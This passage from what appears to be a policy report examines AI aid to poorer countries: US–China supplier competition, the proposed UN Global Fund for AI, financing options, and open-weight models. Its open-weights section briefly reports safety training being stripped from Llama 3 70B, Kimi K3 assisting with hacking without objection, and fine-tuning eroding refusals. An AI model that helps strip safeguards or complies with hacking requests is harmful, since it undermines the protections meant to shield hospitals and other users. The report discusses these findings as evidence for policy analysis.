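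| Has exported equipment been a route for spying? | Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters sent data to Shanghai every night. China denied it | NSA documents published in 2014 described intercepting exported routers to install surveillance tools |
| Do the products carry the government's politics? | Many models avoid or slant subjects that are sensitive in Beijing | Less evidence of direct government control over answers |

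The American record on reliability is worse. The United States has changed its policy several times on who may buy its technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, and the Trump administration scrapped it that May. A year later, Anthropic's models were suddenly withdrawn, which could have disrupted services built on them, such as a health ministry's diagnostic service. Blablová thinks such reversals make China look like the steadier partner.

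Control of content is a greater concern with China. Its regulations require public AI services within China to uphold "core socialist values", and a company that trains a model to comply may sell the same model abroad. Basu gives the example of a model that censors material on the right to protest wherever people use it. Customers can change this if the model's weights are open. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that Beijing censors. Few ministries could do this themselves, but they could use a version retrained by someone else.

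Chinese suppliers may also run short of money. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that companies that give their models away struggle to make a profit and may not be able to keep competing. If a supplier dropped out, a country that relies on its models could keep using the last version but might stop getting updates and security fixes.

### What would count as evidence

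Neither side has much data about AI to support its case. UN votes, which critics often cite, are a poor guide because countries that agree with China are more likely to join its organisations. Of the 28 original sponsors of China's 2024 resolution, 15 have since joined WAICO. If those 15 keep voting with China, this will not show that WAICO changed their minds.

Economists have found better ways to test such claims. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by an average of 59% while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and fell again afterwards. Since countries rotate through these seats partly by regional turn, the pattern suggests that the United States was paying for votes. Researchers could test AI assistance in a similar way. If countries receive training places and cheap chips when they join the governing council of the International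 Telecommunication Union, and stop receiving them when they leave, the donor is probably buying influence.

Researchers could also test whether China's training courses create dependence. If China published the names of the ministries that applied, researchers could compare those that got places with similar ones that did not. Critics would be right to worry if the ministries that got places bought far more Chinese equipment over the next five years, especially when better or cheaper products were available. If the trained engineers used their skills on whatever system suited them, the courses would have built capacity with no sign of dependence. Researchers should study American volunteers and loans in the same way.

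Without waiting for the results, a government can find out how long it would take to switch suppliers, whether it could take its data with it, and whether its own staff could keep the system running for a month if the supplier withdrew. It can ask about these before it signs a contract with a Chinese or American company, and a donor's refusal to answer is also useful information.

### Two offers at once

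Competition between donors can get poorer countries more help and easier terms. In the 1950s the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain each helped India to build a large steelworks, at Bhilai, Rourkela and Durgapur, partly because none of them wanted to leave India to the others. More systematic evidence comes from Africa, where the economist Diego Hernandez found in 2017 that the World Bank attached about 15% fewer conditions to its loans for each percentage-point increase in the Chinese aid a country received.

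AI should work in a similar way. Kenya can ask American companies to match a Chinese price, or ask China to let Kenya inspect equipment it would otherwise have to take on trust. A country with two suppliers also has some protection if one cuts it off. Basu thinks many developing countries want to deal with China, the EU and the United States at the same time and avoid their ideological quarrels.

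Easier terms can be worse if they leave out conditions that protect users, such as a requirement to test a medical chatbot in local languages before hospitals rely on it. If each supplier fears that the other will win the contract by asking for less, both may drop the tests. The buying country can prevent this by setting the requirement itself and applying it to every supplier, if it has a regulator able to do so.

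Countries also differ greatly in bargaining power. Indonesia, with about 285 million people, would be a valuable customer for any company, but no company will change its prices to win over Dominica, which has fewer than 70,000. Small countries could get better terms by buying together, as Dominica and other members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States have done with medicines since the 1980s.

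The main drawback of competition is that it takes up the time of the few people who understand AI. Suppose a small government has four officials who know AI well, with about 180 working weeks a year between them. If the UN Dialogue, WAICO, the AI summits and the standards bodies each take ten weeks to prepare for and attend, the officials lose 40 weeks, more than a fifth of their time, that they could have spent testing systems or advising hospitals. Equipment from different suppliers also requires different skills. India could staff three different steelworks, but a country with a dozen AI engineers would struggle to run both a Huawei cluster and an Nvidia one.

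Much of the useful work does not depend on which supplier wins. Local-language data and tests work as well with Chinese models as with American ones. Countries would gain most from competition by letting suppliers compete over chips and services while keeping control of the data and tests themselves. Donors who want to help without deepening the rivalry could pay for the data and tests first.

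## How AI capacity-building could be paid for

UN members have often asked for more investment in AI capacity but have not agreed on who should provide it. In July 2025, António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI in the same UN report that sorts countries into five tiers. The fund would pool money from many donors and spend it under one set of rules.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The idea came from the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body, which concluded in 2024 that no existing global fund had the size and mandate needed. UN funds had little expertise in AI, struggled to raise private money and did not always pay national governments directly.

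Guterres suggested that the fund start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend it over two to four years. It would support countries in the two lowest tiers first, because private investors see little prospect of a return there. Most of the money would come from governments and philanthropies. All contributions would be voluntary, whereas some treaties oblige their richer members to pay into a fund.

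An administrator would hold the fund's money, and a steering committee would guide how it was spent. The committee would include donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients, among others. Independent technical panels would assess each investment, and an advisory group would give civil society and smaller donors a say. The fund would start with clear goals and an exit strategy, and would close once it had met its goals.

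Guterres models his fund partly on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, but his design is weaker in two respects. The AIDS fund's board has 20 voting members, half from donors and half from the countries and communities that use the money, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority in each half. Guterres also wants balanced representation but proposes no voting rule. The AIDS fund also publishes what it pays out under each grant. Guterres would make contributions and decisions public but report spending only as a total, so someone in Chad could learn that his fund had approved a training centre there, but not how much money had arrived.

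### The fund's status in late 2026

Guterres set a $3 billion target at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* quotes his remark that this was less than 1% of the yearly revenue of "a single tech company". That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon and Apple.

In July Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a related UN network on AI capacity, which could share expertise but would not replace funding. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that month, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked governments to establish the fund. In September the prime minister of the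 Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported a capacity-building fund in her speech to the General Assembly, according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026).

The fund was still a proposal in late November. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own account of the Bridgetown summit, reports that Guterres "has proposed" it and names no donor. According to Xinhua, the summit's closing text urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the fund will soon need someone else to promote it.

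Whoever that is will find it hard to win over the US government. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September Michael Kratsios of the White House repeated his objection to "global governance". American officials may not want to strengthen a UN body that works on AI, even through a fund that pays for things like Hausa speech data and has no governing role. American companies, the most obvious source of voluntary corporate money, may hesitate to contribute if doing so would annoy their government.

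The UN already has a small pooled fund for digital cooperation, which supports work such as meetings on AI governance and safeguards for public digital systems. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts total commitments since 2023 at $8.2 million, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts them at $8.6 million. One existing donor provided the whole $400,000 increase. Guterres's target is about 350 times the fund's total. The comparison is a little unfair because the older fund never sought billions, but it grew by only 5% in a year when AI was constantly in the news, even though it had twelve donors, including Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation.

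### What the money would buy

Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal were due to leave the UN's list of least developed countries on 24 November 2026, which would reduce it from 44 members to 41. A delay for any of them would barely change the sums. Guterres expects landlocked developing countries and small island states to need help too, and the three groups together contain 92 countries.

| | $1 billion over four years | $3 billion over two years |
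|---|---|---|
| Total per year | $250 million | $1.5 billion |
| Per year for each of 44 countries | $5.7 million | $34.1 million |
| Per year for each of 41 countries | $6.1 million | $36.6 million |
| Per year for each of 92 countries | $2.7 million | $16.3 million |

At rough, assumed prices, $6.1 million a year would pay for all of the following:

- 50 engineers and technical officials at $40,000 each ($2 million)
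- 100 high-end chips, rented around the clock at $2.50 an hour each ($2.2 million)
- 150,000 hours of work by native speakers on data and tests, at $6 an hour ($0.9 million)
- short courses for 500 civil servants at $2,000 each ($1 million)

That would be a good start for a country of ten million people. It would cover most of what Guterres counts as minimum capacity, and the engineers could also test systems and investigate incidents.

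Equal shares would make little sense, though, because Ethiopia would get about five cents per person and Tuvalu about $600. Tuvalu could not find 50 AI engineers to hire, while Ethiopia could use several times as many. The fund would do better to pay each country a small fixed amount for a regulator and a strategy, plus an amount that rises with its population and number of languages.

The larger fund would give each country six times as much money, which could be harder to use well. A government that now employs five AI specialists cannot sensibly hire 300 in two years. According to UNIN's summary, the UN's scientific panel warned in November that compute and training numbers "tell only part of the story", because a country also needs expertise, relevant data and effective institutions. Most ministries would probably buy hardware if they were under pressure to spend $37 million before a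 deadline.

### Grants and payment by results

An ordinary grant is the simplest way to pay. A government submits a plan with goals and a budget, and the fund approves it and pays out the money on a schedule. This suits the poorest countries because they can hire people before they produce any results. But a government can spend a grant as promised and still achieve nothing.

Under payment by results, a fund releases each instalment only after the country has met a target. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria works this way and has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 in over 100 countries. Its grants can use easily understood targets, such as the number of people taking HIV drugs, and there is strong evidence that these drugs keep people alive.

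AI capacity has no equivalent measure. Guterres's report claims that over 87% of the officials who took a German training course "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". One official cannot implement a national strategy, so the figure probably counts officials who worked on one. A fund that paid for results measured this way would mostly pay for strategy documents.

Countries may also exaggerate their results. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, once gave governments $20 for each additional child they immunised. In 2008 Stephen Lim and colleagues compared the official reports with household surveys and found that governments had reported almost twice as many additional immunised children as the surveys showed. AI results would be easier to inflate because household surveys can't check whether a ministry has learned to evaluate a chatbot.

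The fund could reduce both problems by paying for things that outsiders can check. For example, a country might receive $2 million at the start, another $2 million once its regulator has tested every AI system in public hospitals and published the scores, and a final $2 million once independent testers have repeated a sample of the tests and got similar scores. The first payment matters because a government with no money can't reach the first target. Payments should not depend on how good the scores are, or regulators would have a reason to report good ones.

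### Bonds against future pledges

Gavi also pioneered a way to spend future aid early. Donor governments sign legally binding promises to pay a fixed amount every year for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, which manages the scheme's finances, sells bonds backed by those promises and passes the proceeds to Gavi. The scheme then uses the donors' payments to repay investors. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years.

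To raise $1 billion in this way for AI at 4% interest, donors would have to promise about $90 million a year for 15 years:

$90 million × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁵) / 0.04 ≈ $1 billion

They would pay $1.35 billion in total, so getting the money early would cost about $350 million before fees. That can be good value for vaccines, because a child vaccinated against measles this year doesn't have to go unprotected until next year's aid budget, and the protection usually lasts for life.

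Guterres thinks AI bonds would particularly suit data centres, which need a lot of money at the start. But the chips may be obsolete after five years, and donors would still be paying for them ten years later. Bonds make more sense for the parts that last, such as power lines, internet cables and perhaps large collections of speech and text in local languages.

The bonds also need governments to make legally binding commitments to future payments, because investors will not lend at low interest rates without them. Guterres asked only for voluntary contributions to his fund. Britain and France have made binding commitments for vaccines, but a finance minister may be reluctant to do the same for a technology that could look completely different by 2041.

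### Debt relief in exchange for AI investment

In a debt swap, a creditor cancels part of what a country owes, and the country spends an agreed amount on something else, in this case AI. Guterres writes that this would bring "immediate fiscal relief", but he also describes the AI investment as "equivalent" to the cancelled debt. A government that has to spend every cancelled dollar on AI has no more left for schools or hospitals than before. It still benefits because the money can stay in the country and the government may be able to pay in its own currency.

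A debt swap relieves a debtor country's budget only if the creditor requires the country to spend less than the amount cancelled. In 2007 Germany cancelled €50 million of Indonesian debt, and in return Indonesia put half that amount into health programmes run through the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

A debt swap can leave a country worse off if it would not have repaid the whole debt. If a government owes $10 million this year and expects to pay $4 million, a swap that requires $5 million of spending on AI costs it an extra $1 million. The best candidates are therefore countries that are struggling to pay but have kept paying. They also need a creditor willing to negotiate, and many poor countries now owe much of their debt to bondholders and development banks, which are harder to persuade than a single friendly government.

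### A levy on digital transactions

Guterres's most ambitious idea is for a group of large technology companies to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. A $100 online purchase would generate a donation of one to five cents.

Raising $1 billion would take $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher one. Online shopping worldwide totals roughly $6 trillion a year. If companies handling a quarter of it joined, they would raise $150 million a year at the lower rate and reach $1 billion in nearly seven years. At the higher rate, they would raise $750 million a year and reach $1 billion in 16 months.

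Guterres says shareholders would barely notice the contribution, but that depends on how much of each transaction a company keeps. Visa handled about $13 trillion of payments in its 2024 financial year but earned only about $36 billion in revenue, because most of the money belongs to shops and banks. A contribution of 0.01% of payments would have cost Visa $1.3 billion, or almost 4% of its revenue, and one of 0.05% would have cost 18%. A levy set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer and would leave less room to argue about which transactions count.

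The model here is Unitaid, a health agency that gets part of its income from a charge on airline tickets. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. It is compulsory, and in France, the largest contributor, the law requires airlines to collect it from every passenger.

Unitaid's supporters also tried a voluntary version, MassiveGood, which from 2010 invited travellers to add a small donation when they booked a trip. It closed within two years after disappointing results. Guterres would ask companies rather than customers, so he would not need to persuade millions of people, but each company would still have a reason to let its rivals pay.

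A compulsory levy would raise money more reliably but be harder to introduce. Several countries already tax the revenue of large digital companies, and the Trump administration has threatened them with tariffs in response. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 to keep trade talks going. Any government that sent the revenue from such a tax to a UN fund would risk tariffs for the benefit of people abroad.

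Guterres also mentions donations from cryptocurrency exchanges. The exchanges' income rises and falls with the market, so the fund could use their donations for one-off projects but should not rely on them to pay salaries.

### Gifts of compute

Companies can also give compute, usually as credits that a user spends on the company's cloud service. Guterres proposes matching these offers with countries that ask for them. He suggests that companies might take little or no profit and gain access in return to "emerging markets and talent pools". Credits also cost a cloud company little if its chips would otherwise be idle, and a ministry that builds its services on free credits may later become a paying customer.

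T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries* (2025), a brief from a group of think tanks that advises the G20, proposes putting an economic value on gifts of data, compute and expert time so that they count as contributions. This could encourage more giving, but much depends on how the gifts are priced. For example, a company that gives 250,000 chip-hours and values them at its list price of $4 an hour would claim to have given $1 million. If the country could have rented similar chips elsewhere for $2 an hour, the gift is worth at most $500,000. If the country's engineers also use only 40% of the hours before they expire, it is worth $200,000.

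When companies donate computing credits, a fund should count only the hours a country has used, valued at the lowest price the country could have paid elsewhere. The fund should also prefer credits that work with several companies' services. Donated expert time may be more valuable than credits, since skilled engineers are usually harder to find than chips.

### Money announced and money spent

Announcements about AI in poorer countries often involve larger sums than Guterres's fund, but after announcing a sum, a donor still has to pledge it, sign a commitment, and pay it out. Some projects' totals also include private investment that their backers hope to attract.

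The largest figure comes from the Global AI Summit on Africa, which decided in April 2025 to establish a $60 billion fund. That would be about $1.1 billion for each of Africa's 54 countries, more than the smaller version of Guterres's fund would have for the whole world. Three months later Guterres cautioned that several recent announcements lacked a clearly identified source of money. He also pointed out that even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, it would leave out 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere, ten of them least developed countries.

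The African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. UNDP (2026) describes its aim as "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for ten years. In October the two organisations met in Abidjan to move the initiative "from launch to delivery". They will begin with five countries and want to reach twenty by the end of 2027. In each country, they will look for places where AI could raise productivity, and they will prepare projects and bring investors together.

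The initiative would orchestrate funding from governments, development banks and private investors, which UNDP argues already have the capital. Neither organisation commits any money of its own in the announcement. If the initiative counts a power station in Senegal that a bank was going to finance anyway, the total goes up but Senegal gains nothing extra. UNDP also says the initiative can contribute to a projected $1 trillion increase in Africa's economy by 2035, but that projection covers all AI use across the continent.

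Some funding promises have a clearer source. In November 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion programme for AI projects in Africa, according to BABL AI's *UAE Announces $1 Billion ‘AI for Development’ Initiative at G20 Summit* (2025).

| Programme | Headline sum | Who would pay | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | Voluntary donors | Proposal in November 2026 |
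| African AI fund | $60 billion | Unclear in July 2025 | Summit decision in April 2025 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $10 billion over ten years | Governments, development banks, investors and philanthropies | Preparing for the first five countries in October 2026 |
| UAE's AI for Development | $1 billion | The UAE | Announced in November 2025 |
| Digital Cooperation Fund | None | Twelve donors | $8.6 million committed by March 2026 |

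Only the smallest of these figures is a total of signed commitments. The others would be much easier to judge if the organisers published every six months how much each donor had pledged, committed and paid, with private investment listed separately.

### Too many funds

Guterres warns that several funds working on the same problem duplicate staff, compete for donors, and may each pay for a small pilot project that nobody expands. This already happens in climate finance, where a poor country may have to complete a different application for each fund.

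A new global fund could easily add to the problem. In response, Guterres proposes a coordination platform that would not hold any money. Donors would meet every quarter to compare plans and agree on common goals, and they would use the same measures of success. The platform would cost very little, and governments could set it up even if the fund never opens.

The case for a new fund depends on what existing funds can't do. If their main weakness is a lack of AI expertise, hiring a dozen experts for the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which already has a programme for digital projects, would be quicker than setting up a new fund. A more serious weakness is that existing funds have difficulty paying governments directly. UN pooled funds typically keep 1% for administration, and the agencies that carry out the work add about 7% to their costs for overheads, so roughly $92 of each $100 reaches the project.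 A national regulator that received the grant itself could keep the staff and the experience after the project ended.

### Shrinking aid budgets and other needs

Guterres is asking for money while aid is shrinking. Aid from the main donor countries fell by about 7% in 2024, to $212 billion, and the OECD expected it to fall another 9 to 17% in 2025. The United States closed its main aid agency in July 2025, and Britain plans to cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. In November 2025, even the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, with its long record, raised only $11.3 billion of the $18 billion it had asked for.

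The AI fund would need only a small share of what remains. At $250 million a year it would take about 0.1% of the 2024 total, and at $1.5 billion about 0.7%. Guterres also argues that cutting back on AI now would be short-sighted, because the technology will shape economies for decades. He may be right, but the fund would still have to be a better use of the money than the alternatives.

Nobody has shown that general spending on AI capacity does nearly as much good per dollar as handing out mosquito nets where malaria is worst. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimates that nets in those places save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, $250 million a year would save 50,000 lives annually, if there were enough such places left to fund. AI can make health spending more effective, as it did where screening for eye disease led to treatment.

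Spending on electricity competes less with spending on AI, because AI depends on electricity. About 600 million people in Africa have no electricity. EconoTimes' *UN Official Warns Unequal AI Access Could Deepen Global Inequality* (2026) notes that the World Bank lists reliable electricity and internet among the foundations for adopting AI, along with local data, skills and strong institutions. A new power line helps people even if AI turns out to be less useful than hoped, so it is often the safer investment.

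The UN has begun to help governments weigh these needs against each other. In September 2026 it launched a guide to writing national AI strategies that include costs, and Lesotho is the first country to use it. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026) describes Lesotho's starting point as access to compute under "real energy and water constraints". Including costs in the strategy lets Lesotho's government see what else it could buy with the same money.

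The source of the money also matters, because a development ministry with a shrinking budget might otherwise have spent it on health aid such as mosquito nets. A technology company that gives engineers' time or a share of its revenue probably would not have. The fund should therefore raise as much as it can from companies and technology philanthropists, and ask aid ministries to pay mainly for things that companies have little reason to support, such as regulators and independent tests.

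### Chips that age and engineers who leave

A data centre keeps costing money after a fund has closed. If donors buy $10 million of chips that last five years, the government has to set aside $2 million a year to replace them, on top of paying for electricity, cooling and staff. A fund that lasts two to four years would close before the chips needed replacing.

Renting avoids this, though it is not always cheaper. If a chip, with its share of the server and building, costs $40,000 to buy and $5,000 a year to run, it costs $65,000 over five years. The same money would rent a chip at $2.50 an hour for 26,000 of the roughly 43,800 hours in that period, so buying is cheaper only if the chip is busy more than about 59% of the time. A few national universities and weather services might keep a chip that busy. Most countries in the lowest tier would not, and they would probably pay more than $5,000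 a year for reliable power.

Trained people may emigrate. If a fund spends $20,000 each on training 100 engineers and 40 of them leave, it has paid about $33,000 for each one who stays. Guterres suggests offering graduates incentives to stay and inviting experts abroad to help with projects at home.

Emigration can also increase the number of skilled people in a country. The economists Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides found that when the United States began to admit more foreign nurses in the 2000s, so many Filipinos trained in nursing that about nine additional nurses qualified for each one who moved. But the Philippines had private colleges that could expand quickly. A country with one small computer science department would lose its engineers before it could train more, and might lose its lecturers too.

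The fund can reduce the number of trainees who move abroad by teaching skills that are valuable mainly at home. An engineer who can fine-tune a model can work in London or Dubai, but a nurse who has learned to check an AI diagnosis in Chichewa, or an official who knows how to apply Malawi's data law, is less likely to get a foreign offer. Salaries matter at least as much as courses, because a regulator that pays engineers $8,000 a year will keep losing them to local banks and phone companies.

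Donors dislike paying salaries because it is hard to stop, and a short-lived fund can't pay them for long. This is the best reason to lengthen Guterres's timetable. If the fund spent $3 billion over ten years instead of two, each of 41 countries would receive about $7.3 million a year. Most of them could use that amount, and the money would last long enough to replace the first set of chips and let governments take over the salaries gradually.

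## Open-source AI as a form of aid

Some help with AI needs no fund. Once a company publishes a model's weights, an engineer in Kampala can download the same files as one in San Francisco. In Shanghai in July 2026, António Guterres called openness an important way to spread the benefits of AI and praised China's experience with open models, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026). A free model's value to a poor country depends on what the company has published and how much the model costs to run.

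### What "open" means

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must therefore release the weights, all the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

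*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, lets a developer withhold raw data that cannot legally be shared, which may include medical records or copyrighted books. The developer must still describe the withheld data and list the data that others can download or buy.

Most models that the press calls open source are only open-weight. In *Democratizing AI* (2024), the European think tank Open Future complains of "open-washing," in which companies advertise more openness than they offer.

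| | What the user receives | What the user can do alone | Can the owner take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI | Weights, code and a full account of the training data, on free terms | Run, adapt, share and in principle rebuild the system | No |
| Open-weight model | Weights, on terms the developer chooses | Run the model and usually adapt it | Not the copies people already have |
| Open data | Text, recordings or other data sets | Train or test any model | No |
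| Cheap access to a closed model | Answers from the developer's servers at a discount | Ask questions, and sometimes adapt the model with the developer's tools | Yes |

People use the term "open source" loosely. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) applies it to Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and some of its software, but DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the licence as restrictive. A licence that limits who may use a model, or for what, does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

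### What governments have agreed about openness

The Global Digital Compact, China's 2025 action plan and the WAICO agreement all favour open-source AI, but none is known to require anyone to release a model.

In the Compact, governments promised to "develop, disseminate and maintain" open AI models, among other things, "through multi-stakeholder cooperation". The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026), which promotes free technology for development, quotes this promise but adds that there is no global consensus on what openness in AI means. It also cites a commitment to invest more in open models. A government could keep both promises by funding a single small model, such as one that recognises diseased cassava leaves.

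The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for cross-border open-source communities, safety guidelines for them, and the sharing of technical documentation. It introduces these aims with the words "we need to", which create no duty for anyone. The plan also limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, and each government can decide what is sensitive. A company could publish a manual for its model, keep the weights secret, and still follow the plan. According to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), a new Chinese plan also promotes open-source development.

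RCC lists support for an "open-source ecosystem" among WAICO's main functions. Xinhua reports only that WAICO will encourage its members to build one together, and the Chinese foreign ministry leaves open source out of its summary of the agreement. None of these accounts describes a rule that would stop a member from keeping all its models closed.

The supply of open models depends on companies, which can stop releasing them. Meta's Llama models were the starting point for many early projects in African languages. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

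### Free to download, expensive to run

Supporters of open models as aid usually argue that the models cost nothing to license, that local developers can adapt them, and that the adapted models meet local needs. They conclude that governments should promote open models. Odrozek et al. (2025), for instance, want the G7 to build open data sets and open models to narrow the gap between countries.

The licence is usually free, though Kimi K3 shows that it can come with conditions. Running the model is a different matter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each one takes up half a byte, which is a common degree of compression, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. That is about as much as ten high-end chips can hold, with no memory left for the model to work in, so a realistic minimum is two servers with eight chips each. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, running them all year costs:

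16 × $2.50 × 8,760 ≈ $350,000

Smaller models are much cheaper to run. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, to run on a single chip, which would cost about $22,000 a year at the same rate.

A ministry that wants the larger model can usually save money by paying a hosting company to run it. Suppose a health service answers 20,000 questions a day, each question and answer takes 1,000 tokens, and the company charges $3 per million tokens. The service would use 7.3 billion tokens a year and pay about $22,000. Running Kimi K3 itself would cost the service 16 times as much, and would be cheaper than hosting only if it answered more than 320,000 questions a day.

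Open weights can still help a ministry that never downloads them. If the licence allows it, several companies can host the same model and compete on price, and the ministry can switch hosts without changing models.

### Adapting models in Uganda and South-East Asia

In October 2025 Sunbird AI, the Ugandan organisation that tested speech recognition on a small budget, released Sunflower, a pair of large language models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. It built them by training Qwen 3, an open-weight family made by Alibaba, further on text in Ugandan languages. Sunbird argued that a regional team could cover a country's many languages more efficiently than global companies, which start with the languages that have the most speakers. In Sunbird's own tests, Sunflower understood most of Uganda's languages better than the leading models it was compared with.

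Those results are encouraging, but the developer ran the tests, and a good translation score does not prove that a farmer will get useful advice.

A larger project in South-East Asia gives an idea of the cost. In February 2025 a team led from Singapore released Sailor2, which it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on another 500 billion tokens, 400 billion of them from the region. The largest version has 20 billion parameters and supports 13 local languages. It won about half of its comparisons with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

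6 × 20 billion × 500 billion = 6 × 10²² operations

A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 42,000 hours for this, which would cost roughly $100,000 at $2.50 an hour. Even a poor country could afford this with a donor's help. Finding enough text would be harder, since few African languages have anything close to 400 billion tokens.

### How far open models trail closed ones

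Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, but was much weaker at mathematics and at hacking, a skill that a clinic's chatbot does not need.

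The gap between open and closed models can be much wider in the local languages of poorer countries. In a 2025 paper, David Adelani and colleagues tested models in 17 African languages and found that the best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached only 63% of GPT-4o's performance. Both models are now old, and the gap may have narrowed, but a ministry should not assume that an open model three months behind in English is only three months behind in Hausa.

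### A closed model in Nairobi

Developers can sometimes meet a local need without open weights. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to build a tool on GPT-4o that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. They adapted it to Kenyan conditions through written instructions and software design, without access to the weights.

In July 2025, Penda and OpenAI published a comparison of almost 40,000 visits with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no statistically significant difference in whether patients reported feeling better. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, but the study is still better evidence of practical benefit than a translation score.

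With open weights, the clinics could also have kept patient records on local computers and run the tool without an internet connection or the continued goodwill of a foreign company. Governments should therefore promote open models where privacy, poor connections or neglected languages make them the better choice, but not as a general rule, since a general preference for openness would have counted against one of the best-documented projects in Africa.

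### Weights that nobody can recall

Once someone has downloaded a copy of a model, its developer can't ban them from using it, add a filter or withdraw it, as a company that runs a closed model can.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. In 2024 the researcher Dmitrii Volkov stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on one chip. This would hardly have been necessary with Kimi K3, which helped with hacking without objection when the British and American institutes tested it together, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was well behind the leading American models at hacking tasks, but it did better than the Chinese GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models.

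People who adapt a model can weaken its safeguards by accident. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless examples made models more likely to answer dangerous requests. An organisation that trains a model to work in Luganda should repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if the original model passed them.

Local adaptation also makes models harder to fix. If a researcher discovers that a popular open model gives dangerous advice about a malaria drug, the developer can publish a corrected version, but every organisation that adapted the old one has to hear about it, download the new weights and repeat its own training. Some will have run out of money or lost their engineers. Developers could at least keep a voluntary list of organisations that use their models in hospitals or other essential services, so they know whom to warn.

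Poorer countries may suffer more than most from misuse. A criminal can use a downloaded model to attack any hospital with an internet connection, and hospitals that run unsupported software are easy targets. Defenders can use the same model to look for weaknesses, but that only helps if the hospital has someone to fix them.

The harm from releasing a model depends on what criminals can already get. A model no better at hacking than those already online adds little danger, while one far ahead of them could add a lot.

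### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Next Web (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its next model's training to make the model less dangerous. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous model's 33%.

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 points on its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than the one it replaced, probably because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which customers want.

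The model was competitive despite the removal. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by 3 December the model led open-weight models on an independent index. But anyone who has the weights can try to train the missing material back in.

Removing material from training data may work better for biological weapons, which depend more on specialised knowledge. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data of small models. The filtering remained effective after further training on about 300 million tokens of such text, and it did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. But the models could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt, so filtering would not stop someone who already had the right documents.

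### The House chairs' warning about Chinese models

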